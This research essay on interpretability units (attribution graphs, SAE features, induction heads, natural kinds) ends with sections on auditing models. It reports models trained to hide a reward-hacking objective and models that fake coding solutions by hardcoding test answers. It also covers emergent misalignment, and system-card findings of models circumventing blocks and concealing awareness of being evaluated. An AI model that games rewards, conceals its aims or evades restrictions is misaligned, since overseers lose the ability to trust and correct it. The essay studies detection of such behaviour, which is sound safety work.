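One graph came from the prompt "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma 2 2B continues with "Fork". Many river features were active although the prompt doesn't mention water, and when the model continued further, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River". Patel and colleagues suggest that the model was planning ahead. The other graph came from a sentence about the film *La Maison en Petits Cubes* that stops at "won the Academy Award for Best". The model's most likely continuations were different award categories, and each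 had its own supernode.

The planning interpretation needs more evidence. Roads often follow rivers, and the river features may only help the model choose "Fork" over other words that could come after "North". According to Birardi and Paulo, a study of rhyming by Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen sets two conditions for planning: the model must represent the later word before writing it, and that representation must affect whether the word appears. The river graph may loosely meet the first condition, but Patel and colleagues report no intervention to test the second. A simple test would be to ablate the river features and check whether the model still goes on to write "River".

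Patel and colleagues put the cost of annotating a graph with 40 to 80 features at about five cents, and they used the same pruning threshold for the Wikipedia graphs. At that rate, annotating all 1,000 cost roughly $50, or $25 for each interesting graph, not counting GPT-5.4's ratings or the computing needed to build the graphs. With less pruning, at about 585 features a graph, the cost rises to around 60 cents each, or $600 in total. People would need 1,000 to 2,000 hours for the same work.

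Two in a thousand is not an estimate of how common such patterns are, because nobody read the other 990 graphs. The sample also wasn't quite ordinary text, because the researchers kept only positions where the model's top prediction was the actual next word, had a probability of at most 80%, and wasn't a function word. This excluded any odd mechanism that makes the model predict the wrong word. The instructions to the judge also illustrate its criteria with findings from earlier studies, including Texas in the Dallas prompt, which may help explain why both of the chosen graphs show patterns that researchers already knew.

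### Features that recur from prompt to prompt

Researchers can also look for the same features in the graphs of many similar prompts. This kind of recurrence is easier to measure than one where the same arrangement recurs with different features.

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) build attribution graphs for four concepts: toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. For each concept, they train a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects the concept from the residual stream, then build the graph backwards from the probe's score instead of from the next token. The graph therefore shows which features made the concept detectable, even if the model never expresses it.

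Across 100 prompts per concept in Gemma 2 2B, the graphs varied considerably at the periphery but shared a core. The features that best predicted the probe's score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. Palit and colleagues compare this with the finding in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that one task can have several faithful circuits with little overlap. They suggest that these circuits may also differ at the periphery but share a core.

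The reported examples are reason for some caution about what the core is. The most informative feature for sentiment appeared in 87 of 100 cases, but it was about equally active on positive and negative texts, so it probably detects film reviews. A feature for reasoning appeared in 71 of the reasoning prompts and in none of the prompts that needed only recall, but it responds to comparisons such as "formal or casual", which are common in the reasoning questions. A random feature is also an easy baseline, since most features in a large dictionary are inactive on most text. A harder test would compare a concept's core with the features that recur on other prompts of the same style.

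Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, look for groups of features instead of single ones. Their circuits consist of sparse autoencoder features, not transcoder features, but the question is the same. They sorted about 18,000 text snippets into 500 clusters by the model's activations, picked a few clusters that looked interesting, and built a circuit of 200 features for each snippet in them. To compress a circuit into ten supernodes, they compared the contexts in which each feature is most active. Then they measured how often two features u and v end up together, using a variant of the Jaccard overlap:

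similarity(u, v) = (circuits where they share a supernode) / (circuits with u + circuits with v − circuits where they share a supernode)

Clustering the features by this number gives groups that repeatedly play a role together. Among snippets that continue a numbered sequence, one group detected opening brackets and another did induction. Among snippets that end with a closing HTML tag, one group detected the tag's name and another detected the closing mark.

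These groups are closer to model-native units than the supernodes of a single graph, because a feature belongs to a group only if it appears with the same other features across many prompts. The evidence is still limited, since the researchers selected a handful of clusters and did not report how many of the 500 would yield clean groups. The supernodes are also rough. A language model asked to tell members of a supernode from an equal number of outsiders was right 60% to 74% of the time, depending on the model and the size of the circuit, compared with about 50% for guessing.

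### What the graphs leave out

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as revealing a model's steps "(partially)", and the missing parts are substantial. The error nodes guarantee the right output on the traced prompt, but they have no interpretation, so any influence that passes through them is unexplained. A feature that the transcoder failed to learn can't appear in any graph, as Palit and colleagues point out, and neither can a distinction between two things that it merged into one feature. A pattern could therefore recur across many graphs because they were all built with the same transcoder. Counting the pattern again with a second transcoder, trained from a different starting point, would test for this.

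Attention is a bigger gap for some behaviours. In the numerical example, the head gave "Dallas" 40% of its attention, and that number is fixed in the graph. Indirect object identification consists mostly of choosing which name to attend to, which a graph with frozen attention would not explain. The prompt-specific method of Franco and colleagues explains this step, and Arora and colleagues mention extending their method to it. Birardi and Paulo let attention change during their swaps, and they suspect that this mismatch with the frozen attention in the graphs explains some of the failures.

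Each graph also explains only one output on one prompt, and the choice of output matters. Palit and colleagues built two graphs for each prompt, one traced from a toxicity probe and the other from the next token. Ablating the features found only in the probe's graph cut the toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Ablating the features found only in the next-token graph changed the next token every time but barely changed the toxicity score. Someone who looked only at the next-token graph would have missed most of what the model represented about toxicity.

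People still make many of the decisions that determine which patterns can appear. Birardi and Paulo tuned their rules on pilot examples and haven't measured how sensitive the roles are to the thresholds. They also report that their four roles coarsely divide a finer structure. Patel and colleagues instruct their labelling model to leave out almost all features for grammar, punctuation and sentence structure, because such groups make a graph harder to read. This is sensible for explaining how a model connects Dallas to Austin, but it would have kept most of the recurring groups that Cao, Do and Thai found from becoming supernodes, because those groups detect brackets and closing tags.

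## What would make a unit a natural kind

Researchers' decisions shape every unit described so far, from the prompts behind a circuit to the size of a sparse dictionary, so it is hard to tell which units belong to the network and which are products of the method. Philosophers have long asked a similar question about categories in general, and they call a category a natural kind if it reflects real structure in the world, so that what we learn from some members holds for others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* contrasts gold, whose samples all share an atomic structure, with "footwear under $100", which reflects a shopper's budget.

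Philosophers disagree about what makes a kind natural. Barberousse, Longy and colleagues (2020) describe accounts that range from strict essentialism, which defines a kind by its microscopic nature, to accounts based on explanatory and predictive power. Essentialism is little help with networks, because nothing in a network defines a unit the way atomic number defines an element. The other accounts suggest properties that researchers can test for.

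### Kinds that support predictions

The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill noticed that white things may have nothing in common except being white, whereas samples of sulphur share an open-ended list of properties, many of which don't follow from the others. A chemist who identifies a yellow powder as sulphur can predict how it will melt, burn and react. On this account, once we know that something belongs to a real kind, we can infer much more about it than the facts we used to classify it.

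Nelson Goodman showed that a good record of past predictions isn't enough to justify a generalization. An object is "grue" if it is green and examined before 2030, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the record supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first implies that an emerald first examined in 2031 will be green, and the second that it will be blue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, induction therefore requires us to separate "projectible" predicates, which carry over to new cases, from the rest.

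*Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Speaks, 2006) considers the replies that "grue" mentions a date and that grue isn't a natural property. But someone who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image, "bleen", would need a date to define "green". Goodman's own answer was that projectible predicates are the ones people have often used to make predictions. That doesn't help much with model-native units, because human vocabulary has a long record of such use and a feature newly found by an SAE has none.

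Circuit research has a less artificial version of the problem. All of Wang and colleagues' prompts for indirect object identification (IOI) fit both "someone gives an object to the person whose name appears once" and "a sentence with two ordinary first names, one of them repeated". Only the first description also covers prompts that replace the names with labels such as "Person X". Rai and colleagues found that the circuit for names did much worse on these prompts than the circuit for labels, so the first description, which most people would choose, was less projectible than the second.

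### Kinds held together by a cause

Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, explains why some categories support predictions. He starts from John Locke's view that nature makes things similar and different, but that sorting them into kinds is "the workmanship of the understanding". Boyd points out that this view would undermine our knowledge of substances. If every sample of a kind K we have seen dissolves in water because of its microscopic structure, we can expect the next K to dissolve only if we have reason to think it has a similar structure. An arbitrary definition of K gives no such reason. Since chemists do generalise successfully, their categories must follow the causal structure of the world.

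Almost the same argument applies to tasks. A researcher who traces a circuit on 1,000 addition prompts can expect it to explain the next one only if the model handles that prompt with the same mechanism, and the label "addition" doesn't guarantee that it does.

On Boyd's account, the members of a natural kind share most of a cluster of properties because some underlying process keeps those properties together. There need not be a list of properties that every member has. Biological species are the usual example, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* notes that their status as kinds is now somewhat controversial, and that kinds may change as the world does. On this view, a network unit with a stable core and unclear boundaries could still be real. The attribution graphs of Palit and colleagues, which have a shared core and a variable periphery, would be candidates.

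In *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, Craver objects that appealing to causes doesn't remove human choice, because convention plays a partial but unavoidable role in deciding which mechanisms define kinds, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins. Neural networks raise all three problems. For example, researchers have to decide whether the two name orders in IOI involve one mechanism or two, and whether a circuit includes the MLPs it needs but doesn't explain. A rule such as "group inputs that share a mechanism" can't settle these cases by itself, because applying it already requires a way to count mechanisms.

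John Dupré is a realist who accepts a role for human interests in classification. He holds that classifications can cut across one another and each reflect real structure. Botanists long put onions and garlic in the lily family, while cooks group them by flavour and leave the lilies out. Both groupings follow real similarities, and neither is a rough version of the other. Williams and colleagues make a related point about levels. A neuron's firing is one step in a larger mechanism, but it also has its own mechanism, the opening and closing of ion channels, and both levels are mechanistic. If this is right, heads, neurons and features could all be real units of the same network. A unit that supports no predictions still wouldn't be a natural kind, just as "footwear under $100" isn't one.

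### Patterns that shorten the description

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) approached the question of whether beliefs exist through a simpler case, a frame of 900 black and white dots that forms five black bars, with some dots flipped at random. Sending the frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are flipped, the sender can use far fewer bits by describing the bars briefly and listing the nine exceptions at about 10 bits each. If half the dots are flipped, describing the bars saves nothing. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description that uses it is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

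Two people can use different real patterns in the same data. In Dennett's example, Jones and Brown both get rich betting on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors. Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to calculate more. Brown may call his pattern more real, but Jones can answer that his own takes less calculation. An account of IOI as "copy the name that appears once" resembles Jones's pattern, and an account that adds the "second item" signal resembles Brown's.

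Dennett's other example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one simple rule. A glider is a pattern of five "on" cells that reappears one square away diagonally every four steps. The rule makes no reference to gliders, and no cell moves, yet anyone who thinks in terms of gliders can predict the grid with far less calculation. The predictions hold only as long as no stray "on" cells get in the way. A circuit could be real in the same sense as a glider, even though the network's equations make no reference to it and its description has exceptions.

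The test is easy to pass, because any regularity that shortens the description by a few bits counts. McAllister stresses that empirical data contain many patterns and asks how we could tell which of them are evidence of a phenomenon in the world. Martínez and a co-author have a more formal criterion, based on how short a program can reproduce some data when it also receives other information that doesn't count toward its length. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define structure as compressibility but point out that compression isn't the same as understanding, since a zip file doesn't help anyone understand its contents.

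### Four tests for a network

Together, these accounts suggest four tests:

1. **Prediction.** A description of the unit, fixed in advance, predicts when the unit is involved in new inputs and what it does there. It should beat rival descriptions that fit the old inputs equally well.
2. **Intervention.** Changing the unit changes everything that researchers attribute to it and leaves most other behaviour alone.
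3. **Recurrence.** The unit turns up again with a different random seed, model size or method.
4. **Compression.** An account of the model that uses the unit, including a list of exceptions, is shorter than one that doesn't.

The prediction test comes from Mill and Goodman. The intervention and recurrence tests come from Boyd, because a shared cause should make a unit respond to intervention as a whole and should exist whichever method we use to find it. The last test comes from Dennett.

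Interventions can be hard to interpret. In an example from Hu and colleagues, briefly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its singing at once, but permanently damaging the same region causes only a temporary deficit. The sudden silencing also disturbs downstream circuits, so its effect is not a clean measure of what the region does. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation that a part supposedly performs and predicting which later quantities should change, when they should change, and which should not. A drop in accuracy alone can't distinguish between rival accounts of a part's role.

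A test for recurrence has to specify what should recur. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training, tasks and model sizes while the components that carried it out changed. An algorithm can therefore meet the test even when a list of specific attention heads, identified by number, does not.

Compression can help decide how many groups to make, which clustering methods leave to the researcher. Suppose 1,000 prompts each have a circuit of 150 edges, and naming one edge in GPT-2 small takes about 15 bits. Listing every circuit separately, which amounts to 1,000 groups, takes 2.25 million bits. Now suppose all the prompts share 60 edges, but they fall into two groups that each share 110. With a single group, we list the 60 shared edges once and the other 90 for each prompt, which takes about 1.35 million bits. With two groups, we list the 110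 shared edges for each group, record which group each prompt belongs to, and list the remaining 40 edges for each prompt, which takes about 0.6 million bits. Two groups therefore give a shorter description than either one or 1,000. The best number of groups still depends on how the description is encoded. For example, Bushnaq and colleagues, who group weight subcomponents by description length, have to choose how heavily to count the size of a group.

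### The induction head

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. Suppose the name "Harry Potter" appears early in a text, and "Harry" appears again later. In the two-layer models that Elhage and colleagues analysed, the continuation takes two steps:

1. A head in the first layer, called a previous-token head, copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Potter" now carries the information "the token before this was Harry".
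2. At the second "Harry", a head in the second layer looks for positions that carry this information. It attends to "Potter" and raises the score of "Potter" as the next token.

The second head needs the output of the first, which is why an ordinary one-layer model can't do this.

Researchers can test for the behaviour by giving a model the same string of random tokens twice in a row. The first copy is unpredictable, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens the average loss can't be much lower than ln(50,000), or about 10.8. On the second copy, a model that continues repeated sequences can bring the loss close to zero. The test is unusually strict because the string almost certainly never appeared in training. A head counts as an induction head if, on such text, it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises the attended token's score.

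Catherine Olsson and others at Anthropic looked for induction heads in 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. Models with more than one layer developed these heads in a short period early in training. In the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, measured by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. When the researchers changed the architecture so that one layer was enough to form an induction head, one-layer models showed the same sudden improvement. In small models, ablating the induction heads removed much of the ability to use earlier text. The evidence for large models is mostly correlational, so it is less clear how much their use of context depends on these heads.

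Researchers have also found induction heads without looking for them. Wang and colleagues found four in the IOI circuit, and Marks and colleagues found features for induction in their sparse feature circuits. Christensen and Smith recovered the two steps of induction by decomposing the weights, though in a tiny model they had trained for the purpose.

The attention head itself may not be the right unit. In the IOI circuit, induction heads signal that a name has appeared before, so "continues repeated sequences" describes only part of what they do. The first step of induction, attending to the previous token, may not belong to a single head either, since Bushnaq and colleagues traced it to weight subcomponents that affect several heads. The two-step procedure has better support than the claim that one head carries it out.

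### Four candidates

| Candidate | Prediction | Intervention | Recurrence | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI circuit | Partly. It predicted errors when "Mary" repeats too, but it transfers badly to "Person X" | Partly. Backup heads take over when the name movers go, and the name orders use different signals | Weak for edges, since the median pair of circuits shared 4%. Better for steps, several of which recur in GPT-2 Medium | Partly. 26 of 144 heads recover 87% of the score, for one narrow task and with the MLPs left intact |
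| Gradient cluster | Untested. Michaud and colleagues judged their clusters by reading them | Doubtful. One cluster of "to" predictions had two partly separate routes | Little evidence. On a problem with known groups, the cluster sizes were wrong | Weak. Most clusters in Pythia contain a single output token, so they may add little to a list of outputs |
| SAE feature | Often, with gaps. The "starts with S" feature is inactive on "short" | Mixed. Steering works for many features, but control on IOI could take 32 or more changes | About half of the features in one GPT-2 study recurred in nearly every run, and a tenth in almost none | Yes for activations, doubtful for the model |
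| Induction head | Yes. It works on random strings that the model has never seen | Mostly. Ablation has the expected effect in small models, but the heads also signal repeats | Yes, across many models and several methods, although gradient clustering had trouble with induction | Yes. One rule covers every pair of tokens |

An SAE on GPT-2 small represents each activation with about 40 active features instead of 768 numbers. But the largest dictionary that Leask and colleagues trained has 98,304 directions of 768 numbers each, or about 75 million numbers. That is more than half the number of parameters in the whole model, and the dictionary covers only one place in the network. It therefore shortens the description of a large enough collection of activations, but not the description of the model.

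An induction head allows a shorter description of a computation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table listing, for every pair of tokens, how strongly to predict the second after the first once the pair has appeared would have 2.5 billion entries. The rule "find what followed this token last time and predict it again" replaces that table.

The induction head does best overall, but the comparison is biased in its favor. Researchers have studied it for years in many models, while gradient clusters have been tested very little, so several of their weak results reflect a lack of evidence rather than failure. The induction head is also a single well-known example, whereas the entry for SAE features covers thousands of units of very uneven quality. Some of those features might do as well if anyone tested them as thoroughly.

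### The sceptic's argument

A sceptic can accept all four tests and still doubt that any unit is the network's own. The argument goes like this:

1. A unit is the model's own only if its boundaries come from the network and not from the researcher.
2. Every bottom-up method depends on the researcher's choices, such as the text, the loss, the sparsity penalty, the size of the dictionary and the number of clusters.
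3. Different choices produce different units.
4. Nothing in the network picks out one set of choices as correct.
5. So no unit is simply the model's own. Bottom-up methods move human decisions from the task label to the settings.

The premise about choices is true, and the choice of text can matter a lot. Joshi and colleagues discuss the case where sentiment and topic always vary together in the data. If every cheerful text is about holidays, a method that learns from those texts can't separate cheerfulness from holidays, even if the network does. The choice of text then sets a boundary before training starts. The choice of loss also matters, and may be why so many of QDG's clusters each involve a single output token.

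Philosophers and researchers disagree about the fourth premise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network contains one ideal explanation of its own behaviour, made of its internal computations and learned representations, and that an explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches this one step by step. Williams and colleagues disagree, arguing that feature splitting seems a defect only if one assumes that there is a single correct set of features. Peng and colleagues' atomic theory conflicts with their view, because it predicts that larger dictionaries recover more of one fixed list of features.

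The first premise is the weakest step because it treats all dependence on choices alike. Joshi and colleagues describe two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same. Only someone with a magnet can tell them apart. The choice of tool determines whether we notice the difference, but the difference was there before. Other choices create the boundary. For example, an algorithm told to make exactly 400 clusters will make 400, whether or not the tokens fall into groups at all.

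Researchers can tell these cases apart by changing the choice and seeing whether the result changes. If the same unit appears with different seeds, texts, dictionary sizes and methods, it doesn't matter that researchers had to choose one of each to find it. On this reply, people do make choices, but the choices don't always matter. The disagreement is therefore about premise 3, which experiments can test.

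Joshi and colleagues borrow the notion of an equivalence class from causal inference. They define it as the set of hypotheses that the available interactions with a model can't distinguish. Researchers are entitled to claim only what all the hypotheses in the class have in common. For example, when SAE features change between runs but together cover much the same region, the evidence supports the claim that the network uses this region, but not that any single direction in it is one of the network's units.

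### What changes when the choices change

| Choice | What changes | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed of an SAE | Many individual features | A stable group of features, and much of the region that the unstable ones cover |
| Number of units allowed | SAE features split, merge or absorb one another | The number of weight subcomponents in use stays between 6,500 and 7,000 |
| Text used to train an SAE | 41–74% of feature directions have no match in a pair of collections | The other 26–59% |
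| Attribution method | Most of the parts in a task's circuit | Circuits of heads and MLP blocks are consistent but not specific, and circuits of neurons the reverse |
| Model | Which heads do the work | Induction, and five broad groups of tasks |

Premise 3 is therefore true of many units but not all. The surviving results tend to be coarser than the units researchers usually name: a region instead of a direction, a procedure instead of a head, a count of subcomponents instead of a list. The main exception is the stable group of SAE features, which are fine-grained but still recur.

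The reply is limited because researchers can vary only the choices they think of, and methods that agree may share an assumption. Nearly all SAEs rely on the assumptions that features are directions and that few are active at once, so agreement between two SAEs isn't evidence for either assumption. Decomposing weights and measuring behaviour on random strings share fewer assumptions, so their agreement about induction is stronger evidence.

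Craver's point also applies to measuring agreement. To say that a feature "reappears", researchers have to choose a threshold, usually a cosine similarity of 0.7, and decide whether to compare encoder weights, decoder weights or effects on the output. Different definitions may explain part of the gap between Paulo and Belrose's figures and those of Gerasimov and colleagues, and no experiment can determine which definition is right. But a convention that changes a percentage is much less damaging than one that determines whether there is anything to find.

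Gradient clusters, which did worst in the comparison, would take fairly little compute to test this way. Researchers could repeat the clustering 100 times with different samples of text, numbers of clusters and starting points. For each pair of tokens, they would record how often the two land in the same cluster, out of the runs that include both. Where pairs are together in nearly every run, or in almost none, the cluster boundaries don't depend on the settings. If most pairs were together about half the time, the sceptic would be right about these clusters.

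## Finding safety-relevant behaviour that nobody thought to look for

A cluster or feature can lead researchers to harmful model behaviour that nobody had thought to test for, even if its boundaries are blurred and it isn't a natural kind. Top-down studies start from a behaviour that someone has already named, so they can find unexpected problems only by luck. But they are better at showing whether a suspected problem is real and how often it occurs.

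### Measuring a risk that somebody has named

A top-down study needs a named behaviour, examples and a measure of success. For harmful behaviour, that means prompts that bring it out and a measure that works on open-ended answers. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) used 44 prompts, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. It counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. A language model graded the answers, and the researchers read samples of the high-scoring ones to check the grades.

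With a measure like this, researchers can estimate an upper limit on a risk. If a behaviour occurred in 1% of answers to some kind of prompt, there would be only about a 5% chance that a sample of 300 answers contained no examples of it. Finding none in 300 answers is therefore fairly good evidence that the rate on such prompts is below 1%. A bottom-up search gives no comparable assurance, because a behaviour that is present can fail to show up as a cluster or feature for many reasons.

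A low score is reassuring only about behaviour that the definition and the prompts cover. Miles Wang and colleagues also tested a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems. It scored 0% on the 44 prompts, but in other tests it deceived people and sabotaged oversight more than before. A fixed set of prompts does occasionally reveal unexpected behaviour. A version of GPT-4o without safety training scored 7%, partly because it suggested suicide to a vulnerable user, which the researchers hadn't known it did.

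### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and others at Anthropic tested whether teams could find a hidden objective that the researchers had deliberately trained into a model. They trained the model to exploit biases in reward models, which score answers during training, and to conceal that it did so. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. This is encouraging, but four teams are too few to show which of their methods led to success.

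In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases, for example that reward models give higher scores to answers that recommend a film. They then trained it to prefer answers that exploited 46 of these biases. The model also became more likely to exploit five biases left out of this second stage, which suggests that it had a general aim of getting high scores from the reward model. Finally, it learned not to reveal this aim.

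After that, the model almost never mentioned the biases when questioned in several ways. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder and examined the 20 features that were most active, over many training prompts, at the token that introduces the model's answer. One of them was also active wherever the model exploited a bias, including when it gave a country's population in brackets, used needless decimal places, recommended a film or urged the user to vote. These behaviours look unrelated to a person, and a top-down study of any one of them might have explained only a harmless habit, but the feature groups them by the objective they share.

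This falls short of discovery, though, because the researchers already knew the biases and searched the data that had taught the model to exploit them. In the original Llama, the feature responds mainly to text about chemistry and technology and only partly to machine learning, so an auditor who read its usual description might have passed over it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues did not run an audit with the feature and don't know whether it would have helped.

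AuditBench is a more direct test. It has 56 models, one for each combination of 14 hidden behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two ways of training the model not to confess. One behaviour is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An automated investigator, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, chats with a model, uses one extra tool and then makes ten guesses at the model's hidden behaviour. It makes 16 attempts for each combination of model and tool.

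| Tool added to ordinary chat | Attempts that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from a standard set of 106 test scenarios | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Varied prompts written by a helper model (three versions) | 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0% |

SAE features gave little overall benefit on any type of model, but they helped in some cases. One model was sceptical about regulating AI, but only when discussing specific legislation. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAE features. Features for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. With helper-written prompts, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts.

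Another model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the test cases. The SAE returned a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which was a good clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easier than thinking of the right one. Their investigator also knew that every model had a hidden behaviour, an advantage that real auditors lack.

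### Comparing a model before and after training

Jan Betley and others found that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code, gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. It is a good test for bottom-up methods because nobody would have predicted it from a description of the training data. Miles Wang and colleagues note that we use different concepts to describe the training task ("producing insecure code") and its effect ("being generally evil").

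To find out what had changed inside the model, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on a middle layer of GPT-4o. They then compared the model with versions fine-tuned on bad code or bad advice:

1. Run both versions on the same 44 prompts and record the average activation of every feature.
2. Rank the features by how much they rose after fine-tuning, and keep 1,000.
3. Add each feature's direction to the original model's activations, and keep the features that cause the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of the answers coherent.
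4. Read the text that activates the features that remain.

This left ten features. The strongest responds mostly to quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others concern sarcasm. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

When the researchers ranked features on the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. Someone could have found them by reading 100 descriptions, without any test for misalignment. The researchers also mixed good and bad examples in a training set of 6,000. With only 5% bad examples, the toxic persona feature had already risen substantially, while the misalignment score was still 0%. The score rose only when 25% of the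 health advice, or 75% of the code, was bad.

However, this is an early warning only in hindsight. The researchers monitored that feature because they already knew it mattered, whereas someone with a list of 1,000 rising features would need a reason to pick it out. Miles Wang and colleagues call their case relatively straightforward. They knew the behaviour and had prompts that elicited it. The fine-tuning was also short and narrow, so the harmful change was probably one of the largest.

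*Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* partly replicated the result in two small models, finding features for villains and for gaslighting. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the features that decreased. The one that fell the most, which a search ranking only the increases would miss, seemed to represent the model's ordinary assistant persona. Strengthening it brought misalignment below 1%.

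Fine-tuning also changes many harmless things. A model trained on bad medical advice will have more active medical features whether or not it has become malicious. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) cancels out such shifts by comparing two copies of a model, for example one trained on good medical advice and one on bad. If a medical feature rises by 3 in both copies, the difference between them is 0, but if a toxic feature rises by 2 in only one, the difference is 2. The study keeps the 200 features with the largest increases and the 200 with the largest decreases for each subject. People then choose among them by description, giving priority to themes such as harmful content, deception and mockery. This is sensible for explaining a known problem, but it again relies on a human list of what to look for. A feature for an unfamiliar kind of harm could rank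 in the top 200 and still be dropped at this step.

The features that change most also don't necessarily cause the behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore work with a single model and compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, one bad and one good. They score each feature much as edge attribution patching scores edges, multiplying the gap between its activation and its average activation by how sensitive the loss on the answer is to the feature. An unusually strong activation therefore adds nothing to the score if it doesn't affect the answer. They then subtract the good answer's score from the bad answer's and average the differences over pairs.

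They applied this to emergent misalignment, using 35 pairs, and to a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't, using 148. In both cases, the 100 features with the highest attribution included more that could steer the behaviour than the 100 whose activation differed most between a misaligned and an aligned model. The same feature came first both times. It is active on heated political argument, and steering with it produces provocative, extreme text. A set of human categories would list malice and excessive agreement separately, and few people would have looked for a connection. But the method needs examples of the bad behaviour, so it is better suited to connecting known problems than to finding new ones.

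### Internal evidence in the 2026 system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports the company's tests of the model. A passage quoted in the forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes episodes in which earlier versions of the model acted against restrictions. In one, the model tried to get around a block that it had acknowledged was appropriate. Features associated with concealment, manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active during these episodes. Anthropic took this to indicate that the model was aware of being deceptive, which its answers and written reasoning had left ambiguous. The features helped researchers interpret behaviour that they had already noticed.

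A second finding is closer to something that behavioural tests had missed. According to the commentator akulakov, in *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*, the same card reports that in roughly 29% of test sessions, the model's activations showed that it took the session for an evaluation, although it didn't mention this. The evidence came from activation verbalisers, which translate activations into text. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains how to train a verbaliser alongside a second model that tries to reconstruct the activation from the verbaliser's description alone. Training rewards both models for a close match, so the descriptions have to carry information about the activation. They can mention things that nobody listed in advance, which makes them promising for discovery, but a description could support a good reconstruction and still contain false details.

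Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, reports that the model doesn't always say so when it is aware of being tested or graded. It also reports internal evidence that the model knows some of its reckless actions are transgressive while it is taking them. These findings matter because a good score means less if the model recognised the test. But awareness of being tested was already a named category with its own measurements, and none of the findings came from investigating an unlabelled feature and discovering a harmful behaviour that nobody had suspected.

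### Why a poor detector can still help with discovery

Several evaluations have found SAEs disappointing. Subhash Kantamneni and others collected 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They trained one classifier on the activations of Gemma 2 9B and another on SAE features computed from those activations. The SAE version did no better, even when examples were scarce, unbalanced or wrongly labelled. In a second evaluation with 500 concepts, four simpler methods, including asking a language model, were better than an SAE at detecting concepts. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better at steering the model.

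The detection result isn't surprising, because an SAE computes its features from the activations, so it can lose information but can't add any. An ordinary classifier can find whatever direction best separates labelled examples, but somebody must first name the concept and label the examples.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) base their argument in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* on the difference between detecting or steering a known concept and discovering an unknown one. In one of their examples, researchers wanted to know what made people click on news headlines. They trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on vector representations of the headlines, selected the features that predicted engagement and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically supported hypotheses than methods without an SAE. A similar study of the human ratings used to train chatbots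 found that raters often preferred toxic responses, which is a safety problem in the training data.

A feature that is too unreliable to use as a detector can also help people discover a behaviour. If a feature is active on 60% of the texts that show some harmful behaviour, a monitor based on it would miss the other 40%. But a person who reads its 20 strongest examples may be able to name the behaviour, then label new texts and train a classifier that doesn't use the feature. Similarly, the "starts with S" feature that is inactive on "short" would be an unreliable test of whether a word starts with S, but we can still learn from it that the model represents first letters.

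I think this reconciles the negative results with the positive ones, but the AuditBench results fit it poorly. Identifying a hidden behaviour is a discovery task, yet SAE features helped little. A likely reason is that researchers in the headline study had a number to predict, which they could use to choose which features to read. An auditor looking for unknown harm has thousands of features and nothing to rank them by. Comparing two versions of a model partly solves this, because the auditor can rank features by how much they changed.

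Peng, Movva and colleagues also acknowledge that newer work has improved SAEs on known concepts, and that some researchers consider known concepts the more important problem.

### A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 tokens

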